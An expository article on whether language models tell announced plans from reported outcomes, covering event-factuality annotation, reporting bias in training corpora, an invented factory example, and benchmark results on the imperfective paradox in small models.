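# Whether language models distinguish announced plans from events that actually occurred

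## What an announcement says and what it leaves open

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. Much of that text, such as timetables, press releases, conference programmes and announcements of launch dates, describes events that had not yet happened when it was written. Other text, such as news reports, minutes and histories, was written afterwards. Because plans can be delayed or abandoned, a model needs to distinguish between the two kinds of text to answer reliably when someone asks what happened.

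In an invented example, a company announces on 3 March that its new factory will open on 1 June. Someone who looks into it later finds four documents.

| Document | Date | Wording | Evidence for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 3 March | "The factory will open on 1 June." | The company named this date in public | Whether the company meant it, and whether the factory opened |
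| Calendar entry | March | "Factory opening, 1 June, 10:00" | Somebody expected the opening on that day | Whether the plan changed and nobody corrected the entry |
| Preview article | 31 May | "The factory opens tomorrow." | The reporter knew of no delay the day before | What happened on the day |
| Report of the opening | 2 June | "The factory opened yesterday." | The factory opened | How the reporter knows |

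The press release, the calendar entry and the preview are announcements. In an announcement, somebody says that something will happen, or that they plan, schedule or promise it, before anyone knows the outcome. The article of 2 June is an outcome report, a text written afterwards about whether and how the thing happened. It would still be an outcome report if it reported that the gates stayed shut.

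An announcement and an outcome report can agree on every name, place and date and still serve different purposes. An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, shows the difference. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the husband has to make his trolley match his list, while the detective has to make his list match the trolley. If butter is on both lists but not in the trolley, the husband has forgotten something and the detective's list is false. The company's press release is mostly like the husband's list, and the report of 2 June is like the detective's. The comparison is inexact because the encyclopedia groups predictions with the detective's list, and the same sentence can be a commitment or a prediction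 depending on the speaker. "The factory will open on 1 June" is a commitment when the company says it and a prediction when a stock analyst does.

### How far each document can be trusted

The press release is firm evidence of a public commitment but weaker evidence of what the managers expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of going has still made a promise, though an insincere one.

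An old press release also may not change when the plan does. In American securities law, *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code covers "forward-looking statements" by listed companies, including management's plans and objectives for future operations. With some exceptions, it protects a company from private lawsuits under that chapter over such a statement if the company labels it and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The provision also creates no duty to update the statement. Other rules may require the company to disclose a delay, but the page of 3 March can stay online unchanged.

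Calendar entries have a different weakness. *RFC 5545 iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009) sets out the standard format in which calendar programs exchange entries. An organiser can mark an event as tentative, confirmed or cancelled, but not as having taken place. (A to-do item can be marked "completed", with the date and time of completion.) So the factory opening marked "confirmed" on 31 May is still marked "confirmed" ten years later, whether or not it took place.

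Websites that list events often use a shared vocabulary called schema.org, which lets search engines read the details. Artsdata's *EventStatusType*, a page from a Canadian arts data project, lists its five event statuses: cancelled, moved online, postponed, rescheduled and scheduled. *EventScheduled* is defined as covering an event that "is taking place or has taken place" on its start date as scheduled, and software assumes this value if the site's owner enters nothing. A listing for the factory opening therefore has the same status before the day, after the opening happens, and after it falls through if nobody edits the page. According to the schema.org page for *eventStatus*, the field that holds these values, between 100,000 and 1 million web domains use it, based on Google's index in May 2026, but the page's count does not show how many of them ever change the value.

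The preview of 31 May is better evidence than the March press release, since nearly three months have passed and the reporter has heard of no cancellation. But if the reporter reworded the press release without checking with anyone, the preview adds only a newer date. The same doubt applies to the report of 2 June, because a reporter can write about an opening from the printed programme without attending. Historians address such questions through source criticism, which starts with who made a document, when, and for what purpose.

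### Event factuality

Linguists use the term "event factuality" for the information in a text about whether an event is a real situation, has no counterpart in the world, or is uncertain, as Saurí (2008) defines it in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*. The term covers only how the text presents the event. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012) stress in *Are You Sure That This Happened?* that a text that presents an event as a fact may be wrong, and that its author may not believe it. A false report that the factory opened presents the opening as a fact, just as a true report does.

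Two things make up factuality in their account. One is certainty, which runs from certain through probable to possible. The other is polarity, which is whether the event happens or does not. A source can also be uncommitted and take no position. And because people disagree and change their minds, each judgement belongs to a particular source at a particular time. Saurí and Pustejovsky write the factuality of an event as a set of triples: source, time, value. Suppose a newspaper writes on 4 March that the company said the factory would open, and on 2 June that it opened. The opening then has this profile:

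{(company, 3 March, certain), (newspaper, 4 March, uncommitted), (newspaper, 2 June, certain)}

Without the times, the company's promise and the newspaper's report have the same value, "certain". The model that Saurí and Pustejovsky go on to develop leaves out the times and concentrates on sources and values.

The same difficulty turns up in the rules for labelling single sentences. Applied to the factory, Saurí's guidelines give these results:

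- "The factory will open on 1 June" presents the opening as certain.
- "The company plans to open the factory on 1 June" leaves the writer uncommitted. Plans, promises, orders and wishes all work this way.
- "The company said the factory would open on 1 June" makes the opening certain according to the company, while the journalist stays uncommitted.
- "The factory opened on 1 June" presents the opening as certain.

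The first three sentences could all come from coverage of the same press release. The guidelines test whether a sentence is uncommitted by checking whether the text could go on either way. In Saurí's example, AT&T said it would double its assets, and the text could continue with "and so it did" or "but it didn't happen". The plain future fails this test in the guidelines because a writer who says "will" has taken a position. This describes what the writer is doing reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether there is a factory.

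Other labelling schemes treat future events differently. *Neural models of factuality* (Rudinger, White and Van Durme, 2018) asked people to judge whether, according to the author, an event "has already happened or is currently happening", so the answer for "will open" is no. The top label in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) covers both events that certainly happened and events that are certain to happen. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) instructs the model to mark future events as unknown unless the text indicates a probability. The same answer about "will open" could be right under one scheme and wrong under another, so a factuality score should be reported with the definition it uses.

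The stricter definition of event factuality is the useful one for telling plans from outcomes. Under this definition, event factuality is whether a text presents an event as having happened, as not having happened, or as uncertain. A plan counts as uncertain no matter how firmly it is worded.

### Why verb tense does not settle it

Tense alone doesn't show whether an event happened. "The company planned to open the factory on 1 June" is in the past tense, but from it we know only that the company had a plan. The factory may or may not have opened. "The company managed to open the factory" has the same grammar but does report an opening, because "manage" implies that the action happened and "plan" does not.

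English can put even the unrealized parts of a plan in the past tense. *Future past?* (2022), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses a *New York Times* article about a newspaper columnist and a media executive who "planned to build a global newsroom that broke news". The newsroom did not exist yet, and the post's author thought "broke" was a mistake for "would break". Many commenters, several of them British, saw nothing odd in it, since English commonly moves verbs into the past when reporting what somebody said. One added that "had planned" would have hinted that the plan had failed. A reporter could likewise write that a company "said it planned to open a factory that employed 400 people", with every tensed verb in the past, before the factory had employed anyone.

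The present tense is also ambiguous, because it is commonly used both for future events, as in "The factory opens tomorrow," and for events that have already happened, as in the headline "Company opens factory."

Readers need a mixture of clues to tell whether an event happened. Rudinger and colleagues show that words of almost every grammatical type can determine the answer, as in "Jo never left", "Jo failed to leave" and "Jo's leaving was a hallucination". Small changes can reverse it. "Jo didn't remember to leave" means that Jo stayed, but changing "to leave" to "leaving" means that Jo left.

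Dates also help. *COfEE* (2021), a scheme for labelling events, sets an event's tense by comparing the date of the event with the date of publication, and ignores the verb. For the preview of 31 May, this rule correctly places the opening in the future. But it requires a dated document, and it can establish only that the opening was still to come when the preview was written.

Sometimes the next sentence shows whether an event happened. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018) gives an example in which a passerby calls the police to report a body, but the line is busy, so no report is made. The paper notes that judging whether an event actually happened often requires the whole document or knowledge from outside it. The factory case usually requires outside knowledge, because a press release can't show what happened three months after the company wrote it.

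### Three tasks and two errors

A model can go wrong over the factory in three separate ways.

A language model can misread an announcement. For example, a user might paste in a press release about a planned factory and ask whether, according to the text, the factory has opened. The correct answer is no, and the press release contains all the information the model needs to give it. A test that includes the relevant text in the prompt therefore measures reading comprehension.

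A model can misremember a planned date as the actual one. Suppose the factory's opening slipped from 1 June to September, and a user asks in December when it opened, with no document attached. A model that answers "1 June" has probably taken the date from the announcement. It may make this mistake even if it would have read the press release correctly when shown it. A recall test is one in which the model must answer from what it learned in training.

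A model can also misjudge how likely a plan is to be carried out. Suppose an investor asks on 10 March how likely the factory is to open by 1 June. Nobody can look this up, so a sensible estimate starts from the completion rate, which is the share of similar announced plans that people carry out, either by the promised date or at all. A model that answers "99 per cent" because the company sounded sure makes a bad forecast, even though it has read the press release correctly.

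A model can make two opposite mistakes about an announced plan. It can treat the plan as done, saying that a factory opened on 1 June when it did not. It can also deny something that happened, for instance by telling a user in December that the factory "has not opened yet" when it has been running since the summer. Correcting one mistake can easily cause the other. A model that always denies that a planned opening took place would get a perfect score on a test containing only cancelled openings, but it would be wrong about the factories that opened. A fair test therefore needs both plans that were carried out and plans that were cancelled.

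### What training puts into a model

Models learn mainly by next-word prediction. The training program gives the model the beginning of a text, such as "The factory will open on 1", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or, often, piece of a word). The program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "June" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of passages. This stage is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus.

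The penalty does not depend on what happened on 1 June. The press release continues with "June", so a model that predicts "June" there has predicted well even if the factory did not open that month. A model can still learn the difference between plans and outcomes, but only if someone has written other texts that report the outcomes. For example, an article from the autumn may begin "After the opening slipped to September", and a model with some grasp of the delay will predict the rest of that article better.

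After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning can teach the model to write "planned to open" when the only evidence available is an announcement, or to answer "I don't know." It adds little news about factories unless developers include such news in the texts.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or no text. If the cutoff is 30 April, the corpus can include the press release of 3 March and the calendar entry, but not the preview of 31 May or the report of 2 June, which had not yet been written. For any event due after the cutoff, the corpus can contain only announcements, even if the event is an election or a football tournament that may already have thousands of pages of advance coverage.

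When a user asks in December whether the factory has opened, the model has two texts to draw on, both written before the planned opening. It may not have the current date either, unless the software around it supplies one. With the date, it can infer that 1 June has passed, which makes an opening more likely but doesn't establish one. The sound answer is that the company planned to open the factory on 1 June and that the model has no information from after April. If the model can search the web, its answer depends less on recall and more on how well it reads the results, since the search may return the 2 June report or the same press release.

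## How training text mixes plans with reports of outcomes

Whether a model can learn what became of a plan depends partly on how much people wrote before the event and how much they wrote after it. The closest measurements come from news archives and count references to the future, which include forecasts, deadlines and hopes as well as announcements.

### How much of the news looks ahead

Nearly a third of news articles contain at least one statement about a future date, according to Kanhabua's (2012) thesis *Time-aware Approaches to Information Retrieval*, which draws on a year of news from more than 100 sources. One such statement is enough for an article to count, so the figure doesn't measure how much of all news text is about the future. In one of the thesis's examples, from September 1999, Vice President Al Gore proposed to guarantee all children access to affordable health insurance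 by 2005. Gore lost the 2000 presidential election, so he never had the chance to carry out the plan as president. *Estimating Query Difficulty for News Prediction Retrieval* (Kanhabua and Nørvåg, 2012) gives the example of Cisco expecting mobile web video traffic to grow 250-fold between 2011 and 2015. This is a forecast of other people's behaviour, not a plan that Cisco could carry out.

Jatowt and Au Yeung (2011), in *Extracting Collective Expectations about the Future from Large Text Collections*, counted time expressions, such as "tomorrow" or "June 2012", in about 3.6 million news articles from 1990 to 2010. They collected the articles by searching for 61 countries, companies, people and other topics. About a fifth of the expressions referred to the future. There were 2.7 million of these, compared with 7 million for the past and 4.2 million for the present, which add up to slightly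 more than the paper's total of 13.1 million. An expression counted as present if the period it named included the article's date. So if a newspaper wrote in March that a factory would open "this year", the phrase would count as present, although the opening was still to come.

Both studies miss plans that carry no date. In *Improving Retrieval of Future-related Information in Text Collections*, Kanazawa, Jatowt and Tanaka (2011) picked out forward-looking sentences by hand from *New York Times* snippets on five topics. On average, only about 30 per cent of these sentences contained a future date, from 41 per cent for "nasa" to 20 per cent for "internet". A program that looks for dates would miss a sentence like "The company plans to open a factory". Kanazawa and colleagues also observe that few documents deal only with the future, since journalists tend to add what comes next to a report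 of what has just happened. Many articles would therefore belong in both categories if whole articles were sorted into plans and outcomes.

In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) studied 458 English and German articles with more than 20,000 sentences. In over 2,000 of those sentences, they found writers using references to time to persuade readers rather than to report when things happened.

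Dated plans in the news are often for the near future. In Jatowt and Au Yeung's archive, references to the future drop off steeply about two months after an article's publication. A corpus that extends several years past an announcement can therefore include what people later wrote about the outcome, but it still contains the announcement. Jatowt, Kawai and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing Collective View of Future, Time-referenced Events on the Web*, queried a search engine in October 2009 for pages that mentioned future years. The most distinctive words for 2016 included "olympic", "bid" and the names of the four cities that had competed for the Games, "chicago", "rio", "tokyo" and "madrid". Rio held the Games, so any page from that time that described the 2016 Games in Chicago as upcoming refers to an event that never took place.

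### Past, ongoing and future protests

Counting events is more direct than counting dates. In *Distinguishing Past, On-going, and Future Events*, Huang, Cases and colleagues (2016) created the EventStatus corpus of English and Spanish news stories about civil unrest. Annotators marked whether each protest, march or similar event was over, under way or still to come when the story appeared. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, the stories were randomly selected from those in a large news archive that contained a civil unrest keyword.

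*Using Context Events in Neural Network Models for Event Temporal Status Identification* (Dai, Yao and Huang, 2017) uses the English part. Its test set contains 1,406 past mentions (67 per cent), 429 ongoing ones (21 per cent) and 254 future ones (12 per cent), so past mentions outnumber future ones by more than five to one. That ratio is for protests, which can break out without notice. It could be quite different for product launches or factory openings, because companies publicise them in advance. The label "future" also doesn't show whether the protest went ahead.

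Dai and colleagues trained a small neural network on these labels. It found 92 per cent of the past mentions but only 63 per cent of the future ones. In one difficult sentence, activists "will launch" a hunger strike, "describing their protest" as a moral reaction. The word "describing", close to "protest", suggests something already going on, while the decisive "will launch" is nine words away. When a sentence gave few clues about whether a protest had finished, the network tended to label it "past", the most common label in its data. This network was far simpler than a modern language model, but the same tendency is natural in any system that learns from examples.

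### Press releases and news in web corpora

Modern models learn mostly from general web pages, only some of which are news. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 topics and 24 formats. Format covers a page's style, intent and venue, so academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums are separate formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model was trained on its labels to classify the rest. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens by topic, format, complexity and quality.

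Such labels would help someone find press releases or event listings, but a document's format doesn't reliably show whether an event has happened. In the factory example, the 31 May preview and the 2 June report are both news articles. A company may also use the same news page to announce a planned opening in March and describe the opening ceremony in September.

Automatically grouping similar pages doesn't solve the problem. Wettig and colleagues compared such groups with their own topic and format categories, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The groups scored about 0.46 against topic and only 0.13 against format. A press release about a factory and a report of its opening share a topic, so automatic grouping would probably put them together.

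Developers also change the mixture before training. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.6 trillion tokens of raw text and kept 200 billion after removing poor pages and duplicates. They found that popular "quality filters", programs that score pages and keep the best, shift the balance of topics and formats further. The best mixture for an exam-style test of knowledge contained more academic writing, while the best one for a test of common sense contained many more tutorials. Each of these choices could change how many announcements the training text contains for every outcome report, although none of them concerns plans and outcomes.

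News organisations repeat announcements, which adds to their number in the corpus. If ten outlets reword one press release, the corpus gains ten articles whose only source is the company. Removing duplicates catches exact copies but may leave the reworded ones, and none of these corpus studies measures how often this happens. Each article that remains is another passage in which predicting "will open on 1 June" lowers the model's training loss.

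### Reporting bias

Even a corpus made up entirely of honest outcome reports would give a distorted picture of how often plans succeed. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up phrases in word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006:

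- "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.
- "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.
- "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times.

Gordon and Van Durme's two main reasons are that people leave out what their readers can take for granted and that they write about what they find interesting or important.

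Reporting habits can lead people to write either more or less about plans that go wrong than about plans that succeed. Readers expect a factory to open on time, so a punctual opening may get no more than a line in the local paper while a delay makes the front page. But a company that opens a factory invites reporters and issues a press release, while a company that quietly drops one has little reason to tell anybody. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the plan. The cancellation of the Olympic Games would be reported worldwide, but a town that gives up on a new car park may never announce it. Gordon and Van Durme also expect the reporting bias to vary between kinds of writing, so the same abandoned plan might be absent from newspapers but well documented in council minutes.

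### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to read these as probabilities of events. On this view, if a model gives "opened" a probability of 0.9 after "On 1 June the factory", that does not mean the factory had a 90 per cent chance of opening.

Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but people write about heads more often than tails, so that 70 per cent of written accounts say "heads". Three different numbers can then all be correct answers to different questions:

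- A model that continues text as people write it should give "heads" a probability of 70 per cent.
- A model that has to guess the next toss should always say "heads", because that guess is right most often. Its probability for the word should be close to 100 per cent.
- A model that has to report the coin's actual chance of landing heads should say "60 per cent".

The 70 per cent would match the coin's actual frequency only if the training text consisted entirely of accurate reports, with each outcome appearing as often as it occurred. Announcements don't meet this condition because they describe plans rather than outcomes, and reporting bias can make some outcomes appear more or less often than they occurred.

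The second number matters when a user asks a chatbot a question. If 60 per cent of a certain type of project succeed and nothing distinguishes one from another, "it will succeed" is the best guess for each. A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put almost all its probability on success, even though 40 per cent of the projects will fail. Wagner and Abend think that researchers who call such a model overconfident are often comparing two quantities that were never meant to match.

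Wording is a further difficulty because the model divides its probability among phrases that can describe the same event, such as "the factory opened", "the plant began production" and "the first cars left the line". Adding up their probabilities helps in simple cases, but it is unclear how to classify a phrase like "probably opened".

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer, such as "about 60 per cent", so that the model has to get the chance of the event right. They acknowledge that these stated probabilities are often inaccurate, but cite evidence that they are better than those taken from word probabilities. Some researchers still hold that word probabilities can serve as estimates of events after a simple correction. That correction would require knowing how far the text differs from what actually happens, and for announced plans the difference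 can be large.

### An example with 1,000 projects

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies announce 1,000 projects, complete 400 and abandon 600. Each announcement leads to 10 articles, and each completion leads to 5 more. Each abandonment leads to only 0.5 on average, because many projects end without anyone reporting it.

The corpus then contains 10,000 articles about plans, 2,000 about completions and 300 about abandonments. Announcements make up 81 per cent of the total. A reader who looks only at the 2,300 outcome articles would find that 87 per cent report success, although the true completion rate is 40 per cent. If the reader also mistakes the announcements for reports of success, the figure rises to 98 per cent.

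The size of the error depends on how much attention abandoned projects receive. In the table, everything else stays the same:

| Articles per abandoned project | Articles reporting abandonment | Articles reporting completion | Share of outcome articles reporting completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 2,000 | 87% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
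| 10 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 25% |

The articles reflect the true completion rate only when a completion and an abandonment receive equal coverage, at five articles each. If abandonments receive more, as they might when the projects are famous, plans look less reliable in the corpus than they are.

The relationship is simple when written as odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

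odds in the articles = true odds × (articles per completion ÷ articles per abandonment)

In the original case this is (400 ÷ 600) × (5 ÷ 0.5), about 6.7 to 1, or 87 per cent. Someone who knew that completions received ten times the coverage could divide by ten to recover the true odds. The coverage ratio is hard to measure for real projects, because that requires a list of abandoned projects that doesn't depend on the news.

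### Why a model may do better than the counts

The 87 per cent describes the corpus. A model trained on it won't necessarily estimate that 87 per cent of projects succeed, because it can use the context of each sentence and combine information from many documents. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models correct for some reporting bias. The models gave better estimates than the raw text of how plausible common but seldom mentioned actions, outcomes and properties are. They also overestimated very rare ones, which amplified the bias in their training text. The study concerns general common sense rather than announced plans, so it shows only that text frequencies don't fully determine what a model learns.

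Models can also learn to recognise most forward-looking sentences from the rest of the wording when the obvious clues are removed. Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025), in *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, assembled 19,540 sentences from Wikipedia, about half of them about the future. They hid dates, phrases such as "plans to" and verbs such as "will". Llama 3, a language model from 2024, sorted 76 per cent of the sentences correctly with a prompt alone and 93 per cent after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The second figure needs some caution because an earlier model had supplied the labels, so the fine-tuned models were partly learning to reproduce that model's labels, although these agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels on a sample.

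Besides recognising a plan, a model needs information about how the plan turned out. Some of that information is in texts that a count of outcome reports would miss. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people often reveal in passing what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs, a fact nobody would write an article to report. Similarly, a job advertisement for the night shift at a factory suggests that the factory opened, even if no newspaper covered the opening.

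The absence of outcome articles can also be informative. In the invented example, 300 articles about abandonment can cover at most 300 projects, so at least 300 of the 600 abandoned projects have no outcome article. If every completed project gets its five articles, a researcher who sorts the corpus by project can identify the abandoned ones by the absence of those five articles and arrive at the correct 40 per cent. In a real corpus, however, a project may have no outcome article because only a small local paper covered its opening, or because the opening was due after the training cutoff. Next-word prediction also doesn't directly train a model to notice missing articles, since it penalizes errors only on words that appear in the corpus.

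Kanazawa and colleagues tried to link plans to outcomes by writing programs that took a prediction from the *New York Times* and searched later news for a report of the same event. Comparing only the wording gave a precision (the share of positive answers that are right) of 69 per cent. Wording alone is a weak guide because expectations shift between the first announcement and the event, and reporters describe the two differently. Precision rose to 89 per cent when the program also compared the report with other similar predictions. But the researchers tested only predictions whose events had taken place, and left cancelled events to future work.

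## Tests of whether models infer that an action was completed

Counts of articles show what material a model could learn from, but not how well it reads. The most detailed reading tests concern work that someone started but may never have finished, such as a half-built gazebo. An announced plan is at an even earlier stage, since work on it may not have started.

### Labelled events

Older tests compare a program's labels for events in real documents with labels that people assigned by hand. For FactBank, trained annotators used Saurí's guidelines, described earlier, to label the certainty and polarity of events in 208 documents. *MAVEN-Fact* reports that 4,619 of FactBank's 13,460 labels, about a third, are "uncommitted", the category that includes plans and promises.

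*MAVEN-Fact* is a much larger collection, with 112,276 events, but only 323 of them (0.3 per cent) are uncommitted, meaning that the text leaves their outcome undetermined. Another 105,209 count as certain, so a program that always answered "certain" would be right 94 per cent of the time. Rudinger and colleagues found a similar imbalance in earlier collections drawn mostly from news, but a more even spread in one that includes blogs, emails and reviews.

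*MAVEN-Fact* calculates a separate F1 score for each of the five labels and averages them, so that the common label does not dominate. An F1 score is high only if a program finds most of the events with a label and seldom applies the label wrongly. The best average, 47.6 out of 100, came from a small classifier fine-tuned on the collection. GPT-4 reached 42.8 with five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 27.0, and GPT-3.5 reached 17.9. GPT-4 fell behind mainly on events that the text denies. It did slightly better than the best classifier on events presented as possible (49.8 against 46.8), and both scored close to zero on undetermined events. The language models were tested on a sample of 2,000 events, so their scores for the rare labels are based on few cases.

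None of this says much about plans, because, as noted earlier, the "certain" label can apply to "will open" as well as to "opened".

### Why "was building" does not imply "built"

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) directly tests whether models infer that an action was completed from a statement that it was in progress. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that the carpenter built a gazebo, because the carpenter may have given up halfway. By contrast, "The boy was running in the park" does imply that the boy ran in the park, even if he stopped after a minute.

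The grammar of the two sentences is the same, so the difference must come from the actions. Building a gazebo has an endpoint, and only someone who reaches it has built one. Running has no endpoint, so any stretch of running already counts as having run. Linguists call actions like building a gazebo "accomplishments" and actions like running "activities". The puzzle of why one verb form behaves differently with each is the imperfective paradox. In symbols, with PROG for the "was …ing" form:

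PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a gazebo) ⊭ build a gazebo

The sign ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right side, and ⊭ means that it does not.

In the 1970s, the linguist David Dowty explained the paradox with possible worlds. He proposed that "was building a gazebo" is true if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in every "inertia world", meaning every possible world where events continue from that moment without interruption. The real world may not be an inertia world, since a storm can blow the frame down. The account also suggests that readers easily assume completion because the finished gazebo is part of what "was building a gazebo" means, although the sentence can be true even if the gazebo is never finished.

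### The 400 items and the results

Ma and Miyao used 100 accomplishment verbs and 100 activity verbs, each in one sentence with an interruption and one without, for a total of 400 items. The model reads a sentence and a conclusion, then answers "True", "False" or "Unknown".

| Sentence | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the unfinished frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
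| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
| The athletes were running on the track, but hail interrupted them. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

The basic prompt tells the model to act as a strict logician, to use only the text and to make no common-sense assumptions.

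The main measure is what Ma and Miyao call the teleological bias rate, the share of items in a group *G* for which the model wrongly answers "True":

bias rate = (1/|*G*|) × Σ 1(answer *i* = True)

Here |*G*| is the number of items, and the term after the sum sign is 1 when the answer to item *i* is "True" and 0 otherwise. Each group has 100 items, so every wrong "True" adds one percentage point. A second measure subtracts the bias rate for uninterrupted accomplishments from the accuracy on uninterrupted activities. It equals 1 for a model that answers every item correctly (1 − 0) and 0 for a model that always answers "True" (1 − 1).

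The study tested seven publicly downloadable models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the percentage of "True" answers under the basic prompt.

| Model | Accomplishment, no interruption (should be 0) | Accomplishment, interrupted (should be 0) | Activity, no interruption (should be 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 51 | 98 |
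| Mistral-7B | 97 | 46 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 55 | 97 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98 | 57 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100 | 47 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 50 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 97 | 75 | 100 |

Six of the seven models inferred completion in 94 to 100 per cent of the cases where the text left the result open, while the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 53 per cent. The near-perfect scores on activities are weak evidence of ability, since a model that always turned "was doing" into "did" would get them too.

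Even when the sentence included an event that stopped the work, the models answered "True" about half the time, and GLM did so three-quarters of the time. The interruption had some effect, since six of the models almost always answered "True" without it, but it had no such effect on Qwen.

Ma and Miyao put more weight on accuracy for the interrupted items, which ranges from 3 to 47 per cent. That measure makes the models look worse than the table does, because it counts "Unknown" as a mistake. "Unknown" is a defensible answer about the gazebo, since the carpenter might have started again after the storm, though "True" is much harder to defend.

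### Other prompts and larger models

Ma and Miyao also tried three prompts meant to reduce the bias. In one, they explained the rule about accomplishments and activities. In another, they asked the model to reason, before answering, about whether the action had an endpoint. In the most forceful, they asked it for three ways the action could take place without the result. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on uninterrupted accomplishments, followed by the percentage correct on uninterrupted activities.

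| Prompt | Llama | Gemma | GLM | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 / 98 | 6 / 100 | 3 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Rule explained | 36 / 99 | 60 / 88 | 33 / 98 | 0 / 100 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67 / 65 | 98 / 15 | 38 / 97 | 40 / 94 |
| Three ways to fall short | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 73 / 24 | 0 / 98 |

Under the last prompt, Llama and Gemma stopped inferring that the carpenter had built the gazebo, but they overcorrected and also stopped inferring that the athletes had run. A model that learned to treat every announced opening as doubtful would make the same mistake.

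The last prompt is partly responsible, because it asks for three situations in which the athletes were running but did not run, and no such situations exist. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that it over-instructed the models. The trade-off is also less general than they suggest, because step-by-step reasoning raised GLM's and DeepSeek's scores by 35 and 40 points on accomplishments and lowered them by only 3 and 6 points on activities.

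Model size made a bigger difference. Ma and Miyao gave the basic prompt to five versions of Qwen2.5. On uninterrupted accomplishments, the version with 1.5 billion parameters got none right, 7 billion got 47 per cent, 14 billion 39 per cent, 32 billion 91 per cent and 72 billion 84 per cent. Accuracy fell twice as size increased, although Ma and Miyao describe the improvement as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. The jump at 32 billion is still large, and that version also got 92 per cent of activities right, so it was not rejecting inferences indiscriminately. It got only 53 per cent of interrupted accomplishments right, though this figure again counts "Unknown" as wrong. The comparison covers only one model family, so it can't show at what size others improve.

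### How people read such sentences

The correct answers in this test come from linguistic theory. Three native speakers rated the sentences highly for grammar, fluency and clarity, but did not judge whether the answers were right.

Ordinary readers often disagree with linguistic theory about whether a sentence implies that an action was completed. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) analysed answers from 108 native English speakers, who used a slider from "No" to "Yes" to judge whether, for example, "I was boiling an egg" necessarily means that "I boiled an egg" is also true. In theory, the answer is "No" for 30 of the phrases, but participants gave a strong "No" for only four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Their answers leaned towards "Yes" for 12 of the 20 accomplishments among those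 30 phrases.

One participant reported considering how likely the person was to finish. That would explain why people treated strawberries and novels differently, since hardly anyone leaves a strawberry unfinished but many people abandon novels.

In a follow-up reported in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025) told participants that something had interrupted the action, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. Answers moved significantly towards "No" for only about half of the accomplishments. For some of the rest, like the novel, answers were already close to "No". For others, participants stayed divided even though the text said the person had not finished. Many accepted "I read a book" from somebody who had lost interest before the last chapter, and "I walked up a mountain" from somebody who had sprained an ankle on the way to the top.

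These results cast doubt on some of the answers that Ma and Miyao count as correct. Their accomplishment verbs include "read", as well as "mix", "dig", "learn" and "decorate", which all appear in phrases that Pruś and colleagues set apart because their expert annotators initially disagreed about them. But the small models' mistakes go well beyond this ambiguity. The prompt told them to ignore common sense, yet six of them answered "True" to nearly everything, whereas people at least gave different answers for a novel and a strawberry.

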